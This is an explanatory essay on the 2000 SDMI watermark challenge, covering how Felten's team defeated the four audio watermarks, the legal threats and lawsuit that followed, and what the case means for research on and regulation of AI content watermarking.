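# The SDMI watermark challenge as a precedent for AI content watermarking

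## What SDMI was building and how the public challenge worked

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music and technology companies, invited the public to remove watermarks, which are signals hidden in the sound, from sample songs. A team led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, defeated all four watermarks. The team was threatened with legal action when it tried to publish, and presented its paper at the USENIX Security conference in August 2001. AI developers now hide watermarks in the text, images and audio their models generate, and people who work on these watermarks refer back to SDMI because it is an early case of an industry letting outsiders attack its watermarks before choosing one.

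The record companies founded SDMI in late 1998, with help from their US trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA). RIAA later explained their reasons in a court filing, its *Memorandum in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss* (2001). Anyone can copy a digital recording endlessly with no loss of quality, and compression and the internet had let people share those copies faster than copyright owners could sue. The labels were worried about the MP3 format, which reduces CD sound from about ten megabytes a minute to roughly a tenth of that by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to hear. This made songs small enough to send over the internet connections of the time.

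SDMI was developing a common standard for music players. More than 100 companies had joined by June 1999, according to Internet News' *SDMI Takes on Digital Swashbucklers* (1999), and SDMI claimed over 200 by the time of the challenge. Its members included record labels and makers of consumer electronics, software and security technology. The labels wanted control over copying, while the manufacturers wanted players that people would buy.

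SDMI planned two phases. Phase I players, which it specified in June 1999, could play and record anything. SDMI chose a watermark for this phase from Aris Technologies, later renamed Verance, but players would not refuse pirated copies of protected songs until Phase II. SDMI asked for proposals for the Phase II screening technology around the start of March 2000, with drafts due on 24 April and full technical details on 18 June, according to The Register's *SDMI embarks on Phase II of universal digital music spec* (2000). Record companies would also be able to attach usage rules to a song, such as how many copies a player could make, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2000). The EFF, a US digital-rights group and a critic of SDMI, described these rules after its staff had met SDMI's representatives.

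### The screening rule

An audio watermark is a set of small changes to a recording that a detector can find but people should not notice. eWeek's *Marked Music* (2001) gives the examples of a faint tone that recurs at intervals and a slight change to the apparent acoustics of the room. Unlike a label in the file's header, the mark is part of the sound, so it can stay with a song when someone changes the file format or re-records the song from a loudspeaker cable.

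A robust watermark survives compression, conversion between digital and analogue, and a little added noise. A fragile watermark breaks under the same processing, which a detector can use as a sign that someone has altered the file.

Phase II screening appears to have needed both. A robust watermark on its own could tell a player that a song was protected, but it would give the same reading for a track straight off the owner's CD and for an MP3 of that track from a stranger on the internet, precisely because it survives compression. A fragile watermark separates the two. The rule then runs as follows:

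1. The player searches the song for the robust watermark. If there is none, it plays the song.
2. If the robust watermark is there, the player checks the fragile one.
3. If the fragile watermark is intact, nobody has compressed the song, and the player admits it.
4. If the fragile watermark is damaged or gone, the song has been through compression, and the player refuses it.

| Detector's finding | What it indicates | Player's response |
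| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust and fragile watermarks both intact | A protected song that nobody has compressed | Admits it |
| Robust watermark present, fragile one damaged | A protected song that has been through compression | Refuses it |
| No watermark | An older recording, or one released without protection | Plays it |

This account is partly a reconstruction. In *Reading Between the Lines*, the Felten team's paper, Craver, McGregor and colleagues took from SDMI's call for proposals the rule that a player may admit a watermarked clip only if compression has not degraded it. They presumed that a fragile component of the watermark was used to detect the degradation. The January 2001 eWeek article describes the same two-watermark design, in which a file counts as pirated if it has the first mark but not the second, though it presents this as one possible solution.

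SDMI changed its position on unmarked music. It had earlier wanted players to reject every file that did not comply with its standard, which threatened to make ordinary CDs unplayable. By the time of the draft specification, it had dropped this demand. The Register's *SDMI drafts digital music plans* (1999) reported that the screen would block only illegal copies of SDMI's own protected files, and that unprotected files and existing pirated ones would still play. CDRinfo also reported that upgraded players would still play old MP3s. The challenge itself suggests that unmarked music would play, since removing a watermark defeats a screen only if the screen lets unmarked music through.

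This rule used compression as an imprecise proxy for piracy. An uncompressed, bit-for-bit copy of a protected track would pass because its fragile mark was undamaged. Players would reject an MP3 that an owner made from their own protected CD with ordinary software, just as they would reject a downloaded one. And since players had to accept existing unmarked music, anyone who could make a protected song look unmarked could get it past the check.

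### The challenge

On 6 September 2000, SDMI's executive director published the invitation in *An Open Letter to the Digital Community*. "Attack the proposed technologies. Crack them," wrote Chiariglione (2000), who promised that successful attackers would help determine which technology SDMI adopted. The contest ran from 15 September to 8 October on hacksdmi.org.

The challenge covered six technologies, labelled A to F. A, B, C and F were watermarks, while D and E were meant to tie a song to the CD it came on. D used an "authenticator", about a twentieth of a second of very quiet audio derived from the disc's table of contents, so that a player could recognise a genuine disc. E was similar but also used the music itself, to stop people from copying one disc's table of contents and authenticator onto another.

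For each watermark, entrants could download three clips, each two minutes long and at CD quality:

- File 1, a song with no watermark
- File 2, the same song with the watermark added
- File 3, a different song with the watermark added

Entrants had to produce a version of File 3 that sounded the same but in which SDMI's detector found no watermark. They could compare File 1 with File 2 to study what the marking process did to a song, but then had to undo that process on File 3 without its original. SDMI did not explain how any of the watermarks worked or provide software for adding or detecting them.

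Entrants submitted their attempts to what SDMI called an oracle, a detector that outsiders could query over the internet but not inspect. Accounts differ on what it checked. According to Craver and colleagues, it approved a file only if the watermark was undetectable and the clip still sounded like File 3. The Register's *How the hack SDMI challenge was run* (2000), which relied on inside information, described an automatic search for the watermark, after which expert listeners called "golden ears" judged the sound of the surviving entries. Both accounts could be right if the oracle roughly checked sound quality and the listeners made the final check, and Craver and colleagues do mention golden-ear tests after the contest closed.

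Accounts also conflict on how much a failed entrant learned. The Register thought the rejection messages contained a number, probably the percentage of the watermark removed. The Felten team complained that the oracle did not even tell them whether an attempt had failed because the watermark survived or because the sound had suffered. This complaint appears in a set of questions and answers that Horns (2000), in *Statement Regarding the SDMI Challenge*, reposted to a cryptography mailing list. The team had used the oracle, so its account is probably more reliable.

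Entrants had to accept a click-through agreement before downloading anything. The complaint from the team's later lawsuit, published by EFF (2001), reproduces the agreement's main terms, which became the basis of the legal threat. SDMI allowed entrants to attack only the sample files, and only during the challenge. It kept all other rights, including any under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), the US law that restricts breaking technical protections on copyrighted works.

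The prize was $10,000 for each technology, to be shared among everyone who found a distinct successful attack on it. To collect, a winner had to sign a second agreement, hand over the intellectual property in the attack, and tell nobody else how it worked. Entrants could instead decline the money and sign nothing further, as Felten's team did. In an earlier draft of their paper, Craver and colleagues valued the whole prize at a few days of a skilled security consultant's time, and they suspected that many winners would have to share it.

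By the close SDMI had received 447 submissions, according to Stereophile's *SDMI Evaluating Hundreds of Submitted Hacks*. Those who got past the oracle went on to a second round, in which SDMI sent new watermarked tracks and asked for the results and technical details of the method. This round had no oracle and no unmarked originals. The team refused to take part, calling the second round "unscientific", according to The Register's *Uni team claims SDMI cracked, and 'inherently vulnerable'*. SDMI meant the round to show whether an attack could be repeated, but a method that needs both an original track and its marked version could fail only because the original was missing.

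In the same weeks, SDMI was also testing whether people could hear the watermarks. On 12 and 13 October, about a dozen volunteers from the music and audio industries listened for them in a Nashville studio, as one of the volunteers recounted in Stereophile. Only three candidates were left by then, because SDMI had already dropped one of the four for being too easy to hear.

### What the test could not show

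SDMI wanted the challenge to help it choose a technology for Phase II products, according to *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*, which Oppenheim (2001) wrote on its behalf. The contest therefore had to resemble the conditions a watermark would face once players were on sale, but it differed from them in several ways.

The largest difference was that an attacker would have had more to work with after SDMI players went on sale. Anyone who owned a player would have a detector at home. If the player accepted a doctored file, the attack had worked. The team pointed out that this test would be faster than SDMI's website and would give more information. An owner could also take the player apart and work out the detection method from its hardware or software. Cryptographers normally publish a cipher's design before they ask people to break it, because a system should stay secure even when everyone knows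 how it works. SDMI kept its designs secret for three weeks, but it could not have done so once they were in millions of players.

EFF's description of the system suggests that real infringers could also have obtained original-and-marked pairs like those SDMI gave entrants. EFF wrote that a compliant device would let the owner of an ordinary CD make unlimited copies but would add a watermark to each. If so, anyone with an old CD and a compliant device could have made as many pairs as they liked, while SDMI's entrants got only one for each watermark.

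Participants also had only three weeks, after which the click-through agreement appeared to prohibit any work on SDMI's files. Ciphers, by contrast, often stay open to attack indefinitely. Craver and colleagues said the deadline left some of their results incomplete, and remarked that an infringer would presumably not feel bound by the agreement.

The contest barely tested the two technologies that were not watermarks. For technology D, SDMI supplied 100 correct pairs of table of contents and authenticator, and asked entrants to produce a valid authenticator for a disc outside that set. The oracle returned "invalid" for pairs it should have rejected, but also for one of SDMI's own correct pairs, which the team had submitted as a check. The team reported the fault during the contest, but SDMI never fixed it. For technology E, entrants received the tables of contents of 1,000 CDs but no music,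 so the team decided not to attempt it.

Many capable people also stayed away. EFF called for a boycott, arguing that SDMI's system would restrict fair use, the legal right to copy parts of a work for purposes such as criticism and teaching. It also urged hackers not to give the industry free consulting. According to Salon's *Is the SDMI boycott backfiring?* (2000), the editor of *Linux Journal* and readers of the technology site Slashdot attacked the contest too, while insiders at SDMI argued that hackers could kill the scheme by taking part.

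Nearly all of this made attacks less likely to succeed. Surviving the challenge would therefore have been weak evidence that a watermark was secure, while a successful attack showed that it could be broken even with less time and information than real attackers would have. The exception is the oracle's judgement of sound quality. If its check was rough, some attacks it approved may have damaged the music more than a careful listener would accept, and SDMI later disputed the team's results on that ground.

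The contest also left out one way of getting past the screen. An MP3 of a protected song has an intact robust watermark and a damaged fragile one. A pirate can get the file into a player either by removing the robust watermark or by repairing the fragile one, so that the song looks as if it had never been compressed. SDMI's oracle could not count a repair as a success because it tested only whether a watermark was still detectable, and in a repaired file it would be. In their draft, Craver and colleagues called this a "serious flaw" in the challenge, but they softened it to a "serious question" in the published paper.

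## How the four watermarks were broken

Craver and colleagues first compared the unmarked song (File 1) with its marked version (File 2), since any difference had to come from the marking process. They then used what they found to attack File 3, the other marked song. They worked out the design of only one watermark, Technology A, in any detail. They broke the other three without learning much about how those marks worked, and their first successful attack on A also required hardly any knowledge of its design.

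### Technology A

The simplest comparison is to subtract one recording from the other, sample by sample. This revealed little for Technology A because the marking process had also shifted the phase of the sound (the timing of its waves) by small, slowly changing amounts, which masked the other differences. The oracle still rejected the recording after the team undid this shift, so they concluded that the shift was a separate processing step and not the watermark.

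They compared frequencies instead. A Fourier transform splits a short piece of sound into the frequencies it contains and gives the strength and phase of each. If O(ω) is the transform of the original and W(ω) that of the marked version, then the ratio

H(ω) = W(ω) / O(ω)

describes what the marking process did at each frequency ω. Where H is 1 it did nothing, and where H is 1.1 it made that frequency ten per cent stronger.

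The team's first successful attack used this ratio and almost nothing else. For each short frame of music, their program did the following:

1. It computed H from the matching frames of File 1 and File 2.
2. It took the Fourier transform of the same frame of File 3.
3. It divided that transform by H.
4. It turned the result back into sound.

In effect, the program measured the watermark as a filter on one song and applied the inverse filter to another. This would remove the mark cleanly only if the marking process had altered both songs in the same way at the same moment. The oracle accepted the result, but the team could not check that condition without File 3's original, and the division may only have scrambled the mark enough to hide it.

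To learn how the watermark worked, the team plotted H for pieces of music 882 samples long, which is a fiftieth of a second at the CD rate of 44,100 samples per second. Between about 8 and 16 kHz the curve rose and fell in regular ripples, which indicate an echo. Suppose the marked sound w(t) is the original o(t) plus a copy of itself, g times as strong and d seconds late:

w(t) = o(t) + g·o(t − d)

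Delaying a sound by d multiplies its transform by e^(−iωd), so

H(ω) = 1 + g·e^(−iωd), and |H(ω)|² = 1 + g² + 2g·cos(ωd)

The cosine term produces the ripple. If g is positive, the echo strengthens frequencies that complete a whole number of cycles during the delay and weakens those that are half a cycle out. Neighbouring peaks are therefore 1/d hertz apart, so anyone who measures the spacing can calculate the delay.

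The team found a single clear echo with a delay of about 34 samples shortly before the main pattern began. At 44,100 samples per second, that delay is 0.77 milliseconds, which puts peaks in the frequency spectrum about 1.3 kHz apart. The echo appeared in a lower band, roughly 4 to 8 kHz, which is wide enough for about three of these peaks.

In the main pattern, most frames had two echoes at once, and their delays changed rapidly from frame to frame. The team now knew enough to search for patents, and found that US patent 5,940,135 listed this scheme as one of its variants. The patent belonged to Aris, by then part of Verance, the company that supplied SDMI's Phase I watermark. Felten (2001), in *Declaration of Edward Felten in Felten v. RIAA*, also identified Technology A as Verance's. The patent added little to what the team had already worked out, but it suggested that the delays jumped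 between fixed values rather than drifting. The team could then look for how long an echo held steady, which was about a fiftieth of a second.

The delays fell into six groups, spaced roughly 0.25 milliseconds apart from 0.5 to 1.75 milliseconds. The sequence of delays appeared to repeat every 16 frames, or about three times a second, and the team took it to be the scheme's secret key. Their reconstruction had gaps where they expected an echo and found none. The marking process sometimes added the echo and sometimes subtracted it. This pattern did not repeat with the sequence of delays, so it probably carried a message, which the team did not decode.

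They also guessed which part of the mark was fragile, or meant to break. Compression often discards much of the detail between 8 and 16 kHz, so that band suits a fragile mark better than a robust one. The activity at 4 to 8 kHz could then have been the robust part. If so, a pirate would have had to repair the high-frequency echoes after compression.

### Technologies B, C and F

Technology B appeared to work by removing narrow bands of frequencies from the audio. Some segments of File 2 had a narrow notch in the spectrum near 2,800 Hz, and others had one near 3,500 Hz. File 3 had similar notches. The team filled the notches with random values, kept within limits so that the filling would not stand out, and the oracle approved two versions of the attack.

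With Technology C, subtracting File 1 from File 2 left short bursts of sound centred on about 1,350 Hz. The team guessed that the detector relied on a signal at that frequency, and two attacks based on this guess worked. One filtered out a band around 1,350 Hz. The other shifted the pitch of the whole song by about a quarter-tone, half the distance between neighbouring piano keys, which moves a 1,350 Hz burst by about 40 Hz.

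For Technology F, Craver and colleagues described no visible trace of the watermark at all. They warped the song's time axis, shifting each moment by a slowly varying amount:

f(t) = 3(1 − cos(0.602πt))² / 19,600 seconds

The shift grows and shrinks every 3.3 seconds and never exceeds 27 samples, or 0.6 milliseconds. It changes the playing speed by less than 0.1 per cent at any moment. The team had devised this function to undo the phase distortion in Technology A, then found that it defeated F. Other warping functions worked too.

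### Technologies D and E

The team made some progress on Technology D, in which a short "authenticator" track was supposed to prove that a disc was genuine. Nearly all the authenticator's energy lay between 16 and 20 kHz, where people hear poorly. The team divided that range into 80 narrow bands carrying one bit each, and found that the 80 bits were 16 bits repeated five times in different orders.

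Sixteen bits allow 65,536 authenticators. At nine kilobytes each, a complete set would fit on one CD. There may have been fewer in practice, because SDMI's 100 sample discs included two pairs with matching bits. If all 65,536 values were equally likely, the chance of at least two matches would be about 0.25%. With around 2,900 values, it would be about 50%. SDMI might also have chosen matching discs on purpose, to see whether entrants noticed.

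The faulty oracle stopped the team from working out how a disc's table of contents determined its 16 bits. They thought anyone with a real player could try every possibility, but acknowledged they had no definitive proof. They had not attempted Technology E, but later heard hints that it might have been open to attack.

### Why all four failed

The unmarked originals helped the team most, because they made it possible to find the marks in A, B and C by direct comparison. The work on A then led to the attack on F. File 1 also helped the team work out where to look in File 3, because the notches in B were easy to recognise in a new song once the team had seen them in the first.

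With the oracle, they could try a filter at 1,350 Hz on Technology C and see whether the watermark was still detectable, without knowing how the detector worked. Craver relied much more heavily on this kind of access in a later contest, which ran from December 2005 to March 2006 and used an image watermark of unknown design. *How we broke the BOWS watermark* (Craver, Atakli and Yu, 2007) describes how the team won by working out the design before seriously attacking the watermark. They provoked severe false alarms in the detector and learned from them which transform and frequency band it used, and that noise spikes could disrupt it.

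SDMI had also relied on keeping its designs secret. This went against Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that only the key should need to stay secret. The team thought the principle applied even more strongly to a method that its owner had already published in a patent.

Publishing the designs would not have protected Technology A, though, because its key could be read from the music. A player has to detect the watermark in any excerpt of a song, wherever the excerpt starts, so the pattern needs to repeat often. Technology A's pattern repeated about every third of a second, and one pair of recordings was enough to reveal most of it.

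Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, told The New York Times that researchers had broken SDMI's echo-hiding techniques three years earlier. He thought SDMI should be embarrassed to have chosen them. He was right about the general method, but Technology A was harder to analyze than a simple echo because its delay changed every fiftieth of a second, and standard echo analysis looks for a constant delay. To detect the echo clearly, the team had to combine frames 16 apart, where the same delay should recur.

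The attacks on C and F worked for another reason. A small shift in pitch or timing makes little difference to a listener, but it can make a detector miss a signal if the detector checks only an exact frequency or moment. Designers can make a detector search a range of pitches and timings, but this takes more computation and creates more chances of a false match.

In their first draft, Craver and colleagues concluded that "no public watermark-based scheme intended to thwart copying will succeed", but they removed this claim from the published version. The contest supported a narrower conclusion, since it covered four designs, chosen by their owners, which a small team beat in three weeks.

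### The dispute over success

Attacks on all four watermarks passed SDMI's oracle tests, but SDMI did not accept that all four were broken. The dispute was mostly about sound quality.

Felten said under oath that, to check what the oracle's approval meant, the team had sent it clips with perfect sound and an intact watermark, and clips with poor sound and no watermark, and that it rejected both kinds. Matthew Oppenheim of SDMI later confirmed to him by phone that clips the oracle did not reject had no detectable watermark. These checks show that the oracle tested sound quality in some way, but not how strictly. The team also listened to the approved clips, but they were not neutral judges.

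SDMI left the final decision to human listeners, according to BetaNews' *Security Firm Claims Win Over Hackers In SDMI Challenge* (2000), but it was never clear how good the music had to sound. The Register's *SDMI hack* (2000) repeated an insider's account, first given to Salon, that attacks on all four watermarks had passed preliminary listening tests, in which a clip had to sound better than a 64 kbps MP3. An ordinary MP3 at the time had about twice that data rate. In its rejection emails, SDMI set a vaguer and possibly stricter standard, that an attack must not adversely affect the music.

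In November, Chiariglione announced SDMI's verdict that three of the six technologies had survived and two had been hacked, according to BetaNews' *SDMI Says At Least Three Technologies Survived Hacker Test* (2000). SDMI's judges could not reproduce one of the two successful attacks when they tried it on other music. The vendor of the sixth technology had withdrawn it early in the evaluation.

A Linux Today summary of Salon's coverage indicates that two of the three surviving technologies were watermarks. If the withdrawn technology was the watermark that SDMI had reportedly dropped for being too audible, SDMI was conceding at most one of the four watermarks. The conceded watermark was probably C, since Craver and colleagues reported that both of their attacks on it passed SDMI's golden-ear test after the contest. One of those attacks was the quarter-tone pitch shift, which many people would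 notice if they heard the two versions side by side, so the listeners cannot have required the versions to sound identical.

Verance announced on 24 October that its watermark, Technology A, had survived, but according to the same summary, an attack on it failed the listening test by only two votes to one.

The team stood by its claim. It said SDMI was deciding who qualified for a prize the team had not sought, while the scientific question was whether pirates could defeat the watermarks. The team's position on repeatability was strong, because Felten offered on 23 October to attack new clips under the original conditions and Oppenheim declined on SDMI's behalf.

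The team had less proof on sound quality. They reported no golden-ear result for A, B or F in their paper, and acknowledged that the question was still open. Their best argument was for F, where the warping function came from Technology A's own phase distortion. They therefore expected the altered music to sound at least as good as music carrying A's watermark, which meant SDMI could hardly call it unacceptable while selling music marked with A. More generally, the team was confident that with more marked music to work on, it could reduce the damage to the level caused by the watermarks themselves. Pirated music also didn't have to meet the standard set by SDMI's listeners, because the people SDMI wanted to stop were already happy with MP3s.

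Two French researchers, Julien Boeuf and Julien Stern, also said in January 2001 that they had defeated all four watermarks. Webster (2001), in *JulienStern.org*, reposted their statement, in which they called two of the attacks "random", one "directed" and one "surgical". They published a detailed analysis of only the surgical attack. Stern later told The New York Times that they had defeated three of the four. Even by that count, a second team had defeated most of the watermarks, which makes it harder to attribute the Princeton group's results to unusual skill or a lenient oracle. *SDMI Needs to Secure New Chief* (2001) reported that SDMI recognised two successful participants.

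### SDMI suspends its work

SDMI never chose a Phase II technology. At a meeting in Amsterdam in mid-May 2001, its members found "no consensus for adoption of any combination of the proposed technologies", according to the trade magazine TWICE. SDMI's spokesman, Paul Jessop, said a decision needed near-unanimity and no combination met everyone's needs. Another member told the magazine that support had faded because record companies were already adopting other firms' copy protection for their download services.

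Jessop insisted that nobody was talking about dissolving SDMI, and members planned to discuss its future in September. TWICE's *SDMI Indefinitely Postpones A Reevaluation Of Its Future* reported that they then postponed the meeting without setting a new date. Verance did better than its rivals. SDMI kept Verance's Phase I watermark as its standard, according to Stereophile's *Verance Reconfirmed as SDMI Standard*, and more than 40 companies had licensed the technology.

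Chiariglione, who had resigned as director in January, gave his own explanation in 2003. He wrote that none of the submitted technologies had met SDMI's original requirements, such as that listeners with golden ears should not notice the watermark. He did not cite the attacks. SDMI's listening tests in Nashville give his account some support. The volunteer who described them in Stereophile did little better than chance, but Chuck Ainley, a recording engineer, picked correctly eight times out of eight in one test, which has a 1 in 256 chance of happening by guessing.

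A designer can usually make a watermark harder to remove by making it stronger, but a stronger mark is easier to hear. SDMI had little room to strengthen its candidates if expert listeners could already hear some of them.

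## The legal threat and the law on studying watermarks

Verance had more at stake in the team's paper than the other companies in the challenge, because its watermark was already on DVD-Audio discs and in SDMI's Phase I products. The company first contacted Felten on 1 November 2000, about three weeks after the challenge closed. The dispute reached a federal court, but no court ruled on whether publishing the paper was lawful.

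### The letter and the withdrawn talk

The team submitted its paper to the Information Hiding Workshop, an academic conference in Pittsburgh, which accepted it in February 2001. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment and Injunctive Relief* (2001), Felten sent a copy to Joseph Winograd, Verance's chief technology officer, on 31 March and asked him not to circulate it outside the company. Winograd replied on 6 April that he had not, but that he had described its contents to SDMI, to a commercial partner and to the record companies that licensed the watermark. He objected to the exact numbers in the paper, such as frequencies, which he thought would help attackers without adding to academic knowledge.

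Three days later Felten received a letter from Matthew Oppenheim, a senior lawyer at RIAA and SDMI's secretary. Oppenheim wrote that publishing "would subject your research team to enforcement actions under the DMCA". He urged the team to withdraw the paper and make sure the workshop's copies were destroyed. He also sent the letter to Princeton's general counsel, Felten's head of department, the workshop's programme chair and the commanding officer of the US Navy laboratory where the chair worked.

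Oppenheim argued that the click-through agreement allowed entrants only to attack SDMI's samples. It did not expressly allow them to publish their methods, which readers could use on protected music already on sale. He accepted that the team did not intend to break the law and invited them to work with SDMI on a way to share the academic parts of the research.

The worry about Verance's watermark was reasonable, since nobody could change the mark on discs people had already bought. But when Winograd sent Felten 25 requests for changes on Verance's behalf on 17 April, more than half concerned the other technologies, which presumably belonged to Verance's competitors. Some of the requests would have removed whole passages and diagrams.

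The argument from the click-through agreement was weaker. SDMI required silence only from entrants who took the prize money, and the team had turned it down. The team would also have needed express permission to publish only if the law otherwise forbade it.

On 19 April the workshop's programme chair said the talk could go ahead only if all parties agreed in writing by the 23rd. The programme committee overruled him on the 24th. By then an unknown person had leaked the paper and Oppenheim's letter, and several websites had posted them, according to Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*. One site dated its copies 20 April.

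The team withdrew anyway. On 26 April Felten (2001) told the workshop that RIAA, SDMI and Verance had threatened the authors, the organisers and their employers, and that a lawsuit would be expensive whatever its merits. SDMI stated the same day that it had never intended to sue.

The threat also affected work that Oppenheim had not mentioned. The team tried to withdraw a shorter paper from a conference in May, but the organisers had already put it on the conference CDs. Min Wu, a member of the team, removed the chapter about the challenge from the online copy of her doctoral dissertation.

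### Felten v. RIAA

On 6 June 2001, all but one of the researchers sued RIAA, SDMI, Verance and the US Attorney General in federal court in New Jersey. EFF represented them. USENIX, the computing association that had since accepted the paper for its August conference, joined the suit. The plaintiffs asked the court to declare that publishing the research broke neither the DMCA nor the click-through agreement, and that using the DMCA against scientific papers would violate the First Amendment. USENIX also feared prosecution, because wilfully violating the DMCA for financial gain is a crime and USENIX earns money from its conferences.

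The defendants responded by promising not to sue. In a letter to the judge on 21 June, RIAA (2001) said neither it nor SDMI would take action over the papers named in the complaint, and that Verance had given the same assurance. RIAA's general counsel, Cary Sherman, suggested that Felten or EFF would have preferred a lawsuit for the publicity. According to HITS Daily Double, EFF replied that RIAA's lawyers had spent nearly a month threatening people by phone.

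The researchers presented their paper at the USENIX Security Symposium in Washington in mid-August, while the case was still open, and nobody took action against them. In November, the U.S. Department of Justice (2001) argued that the DMCA did not cover their conduct and that they therefore faced no credible threat of prosecution. It added that they could not plausibly believe the law had silenced them, since they kept publishing.

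EFF had the awkward task of arguing that the DMCA might forbid the researchers' work, to show that they faced a real threat, while asking the court to declare that it did not. By the final hearing all the papers were out, so the team's lawyer turned to material they had not yet published. This included the source code of Tiny Warp, the program that had defeated Technology F, and an article for *Scientific American*, which unlike an academic journal would pay Felten. The lawyer also pointed to Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer whom US authorities had arrested that summer over software that removed restrictions from e-books. Judge Garrett Brown thought the two cases were completely different, because the software in Sklyarov's case had been on sale to the public.

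Brown dismissed the suit on 28 November, and the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Final Hearing Transcript* (2001) records his reasons. Federal courts can decide only an actual "case or controversy", and he found none. He compared the researchers to Don Quixote, who took windmills for giants. RIAA and SDMI had disavowed the letter, which they now called far too strong, and the government had not threatened anyone. Any dispute about future papers was speculative, since nobody could know whether a paper broke the law until someone had written it.

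Brown remarked, apparently following the government's argument, that the researchers' conduct was "clearly not covered by the Act". He had found that he had no jurisdiction to decide that question, so the remark was not a ruling.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) planned to appeal, but in February 2002 the researchers decided against it. EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002) cited the assurances from the government and the record industry, although the team said it would have preferred an enforceable ruling. Those assurances did little for other researchers, since a different company could still make the same threat.

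Some researchers had already changed their behaviour. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Felten, et al., v. RIAA, et al* lists a declaration from Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer who had found severe flaws in HDCP, Intel's protection for digital video sent to screens. He refused to publish the details because he sometimes travelled to the United States and did not want to be arrested or sued. Alan Cox, a British programmer, said he was unwilling to serve on a USENIX programme committee for similar reasons. Both were supporting the lawsuit, but Ferguson had actually withheld a result.

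### What section 1201 forbids

Section 1201 of the DMCA treats access controls and copy controls differently. Access controls stop people from opening or playing a copyrighted work without permission, while copy controls protect the owner's other rights, such as the right to make copies.

| | If the watermark is an access control | If it is a copy control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing it | Section 1201 forbids this | Section 1201 does not forbid this |
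| Supplying a tool to remove it | Section 1201 forbids this | Section 1201 forbids this |
| Exception for encryption research | May excuse removal and some sharing of tools | Does not excuse supplying tools |

Pamela Samuelson, a law professor at Berkeley, analysed the Felten case in slides published by USENIX. She thought it was unclear whether SDMI's watermarks were access controls or copy controls. SDMI's screen determined whether a player would accept a song, which looks like an access control, but its purpose was to discourage copying.

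The industry's legal theory depended on treating the paper as a tool. Section 1201 bans any "technology" whose main purpose is circumvention, and one of Verance's lawyers had called the paper a recipe for circumvention. Samuelson thought a court was unlikely to accept this theory, and that the team would have a good First Amendment defence if a court did.

For Technology F, though, "recipe" was a fair description. The paper gave the complete formula for the warping attack, and a competent programmer could have used it to write something like Tiny Warp. The team's own lawyer told the court that section 1201 "absolutely" forbade publishing the program, although he needed this to be true for the case to continue. If he was right, it could be legal to publish the attack as an equation but illegal to publish it as source code.

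The exception for encryption research was an uncertain defence. It covers the study of flaws in encryption, which the statute defines as scrambling and unscrambling information with mathematical formulas. A watermark does not scramble the song, which plays normally with the mark in it. Samuelson saw some chance that a court would stretch the exception to cover the team's work, but even then the exception would not allow anyone to make tools for defeating copy controls.

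She also noted that section 1202 of the DMCA had no comparable exception. That section forbids people to remove information identifying a copyrighted work, such as its title or terms of use, if they have reason to know that this will help someone infringe copyright. This condition gives researchers some protection, but a record company could argue that publishing a working attack meets it.

Samuelson gave the most weight to SDMI's permission. She saw some chance that, without it, reverse engineering the watermarks would have been illegal even if the team had never made a tool. Felten's team was therefore in a stronger legal position than researchers who attack a commercial watermark without permission, but the team still withdrew its talk.

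### The 2024 decision on AI research

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from the ban on breaking access controls, on the advice of the US Copyright Office. These exemptions do not cover supplying tools. In the round that ended in 2024, AI researchers requested an exemption for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, such as tests for bias or harmful output.

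The request had considerable support. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) cited the many signatories of an open letter on the subject as evidence that legal uncertainty was deterring good-faith research. The council represents technology and security companies. The Justice Department also called for protection, as did the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Copyright Office must consult on exemptions.

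The Copyright Office recommended against the proposed exemption for AI researchers, and the Librarian adopted its advice in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Shira Perlmutter, who led the office, said the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. She suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to help, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

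This reasoning helped researchers in one respect. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy explained that, in the Copyright Office's view, several common techniques do not violate section 1201 on their own:

- using prompts to get past a model's safeguards
- opening a new account after a ban
- getting round limits on how quickly a user can send requests

The last of these could help researchers who study watermarks, since an attack may require querying a detector many times, as entrants did with SDMI's oracle. But the list does not include removing a watermark, and researchers could still face claims under other laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

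Because of these gaps, the council and the researchers want a safe harbour, a rule that would protect good-faith testing from legal action. Existing protections mostly apply to security research, and the center argues that they may not cover tests for problems such as discrimination or inaccuracy. They might therefore cover only some watermark research. An attempt to defeat a detector looks like security research, but a study of how often the detector wrongly flags human writing may not.

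The next round of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. On 28 October 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, with the first comments due on 7 December (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*).

### Bans on removing AI labels

Section 1201 is a poor fit for watermarks on AI output because it protects only copyrighted works. US copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), so an image made entirely by a model has no copyright. A person who edits or arranges AI output can own copyright in their contribution, but the watermark still usually doesn't control access or copying. SDMI's players were supposed to refuse some marked songs, whereas an AI watermark only helps a detector identify where an image came from.

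Researchers may be at more legal risk when they study the detector. Its software is copyrighted, so breaking encryption to inspect it could violate section 1201 even if removing a watermark from an AI image would not.

Lawmakers have proposed removal bans that do not depend on copyright. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 bills and laws on AI content from the US and EU, published between January 2022 and 3 January 2025. Seven would forbid removing disclosures, which include visible labels and provenance metadata as well as hidden watermarks. According to the paper, such bans could criminalise everyday actions, since compressing an image or tidying the spaces in a text can destroy a watermark. The bans could also apply to researchers, who have to try removing watermarks to test how robust they are.

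None of the seven appears to have become law in that period. All seven also required AI providers to label their output, and the only enacted laws in the collection with that requirement, California's S 942 and the EU AI Act, contain no general ban on removal.

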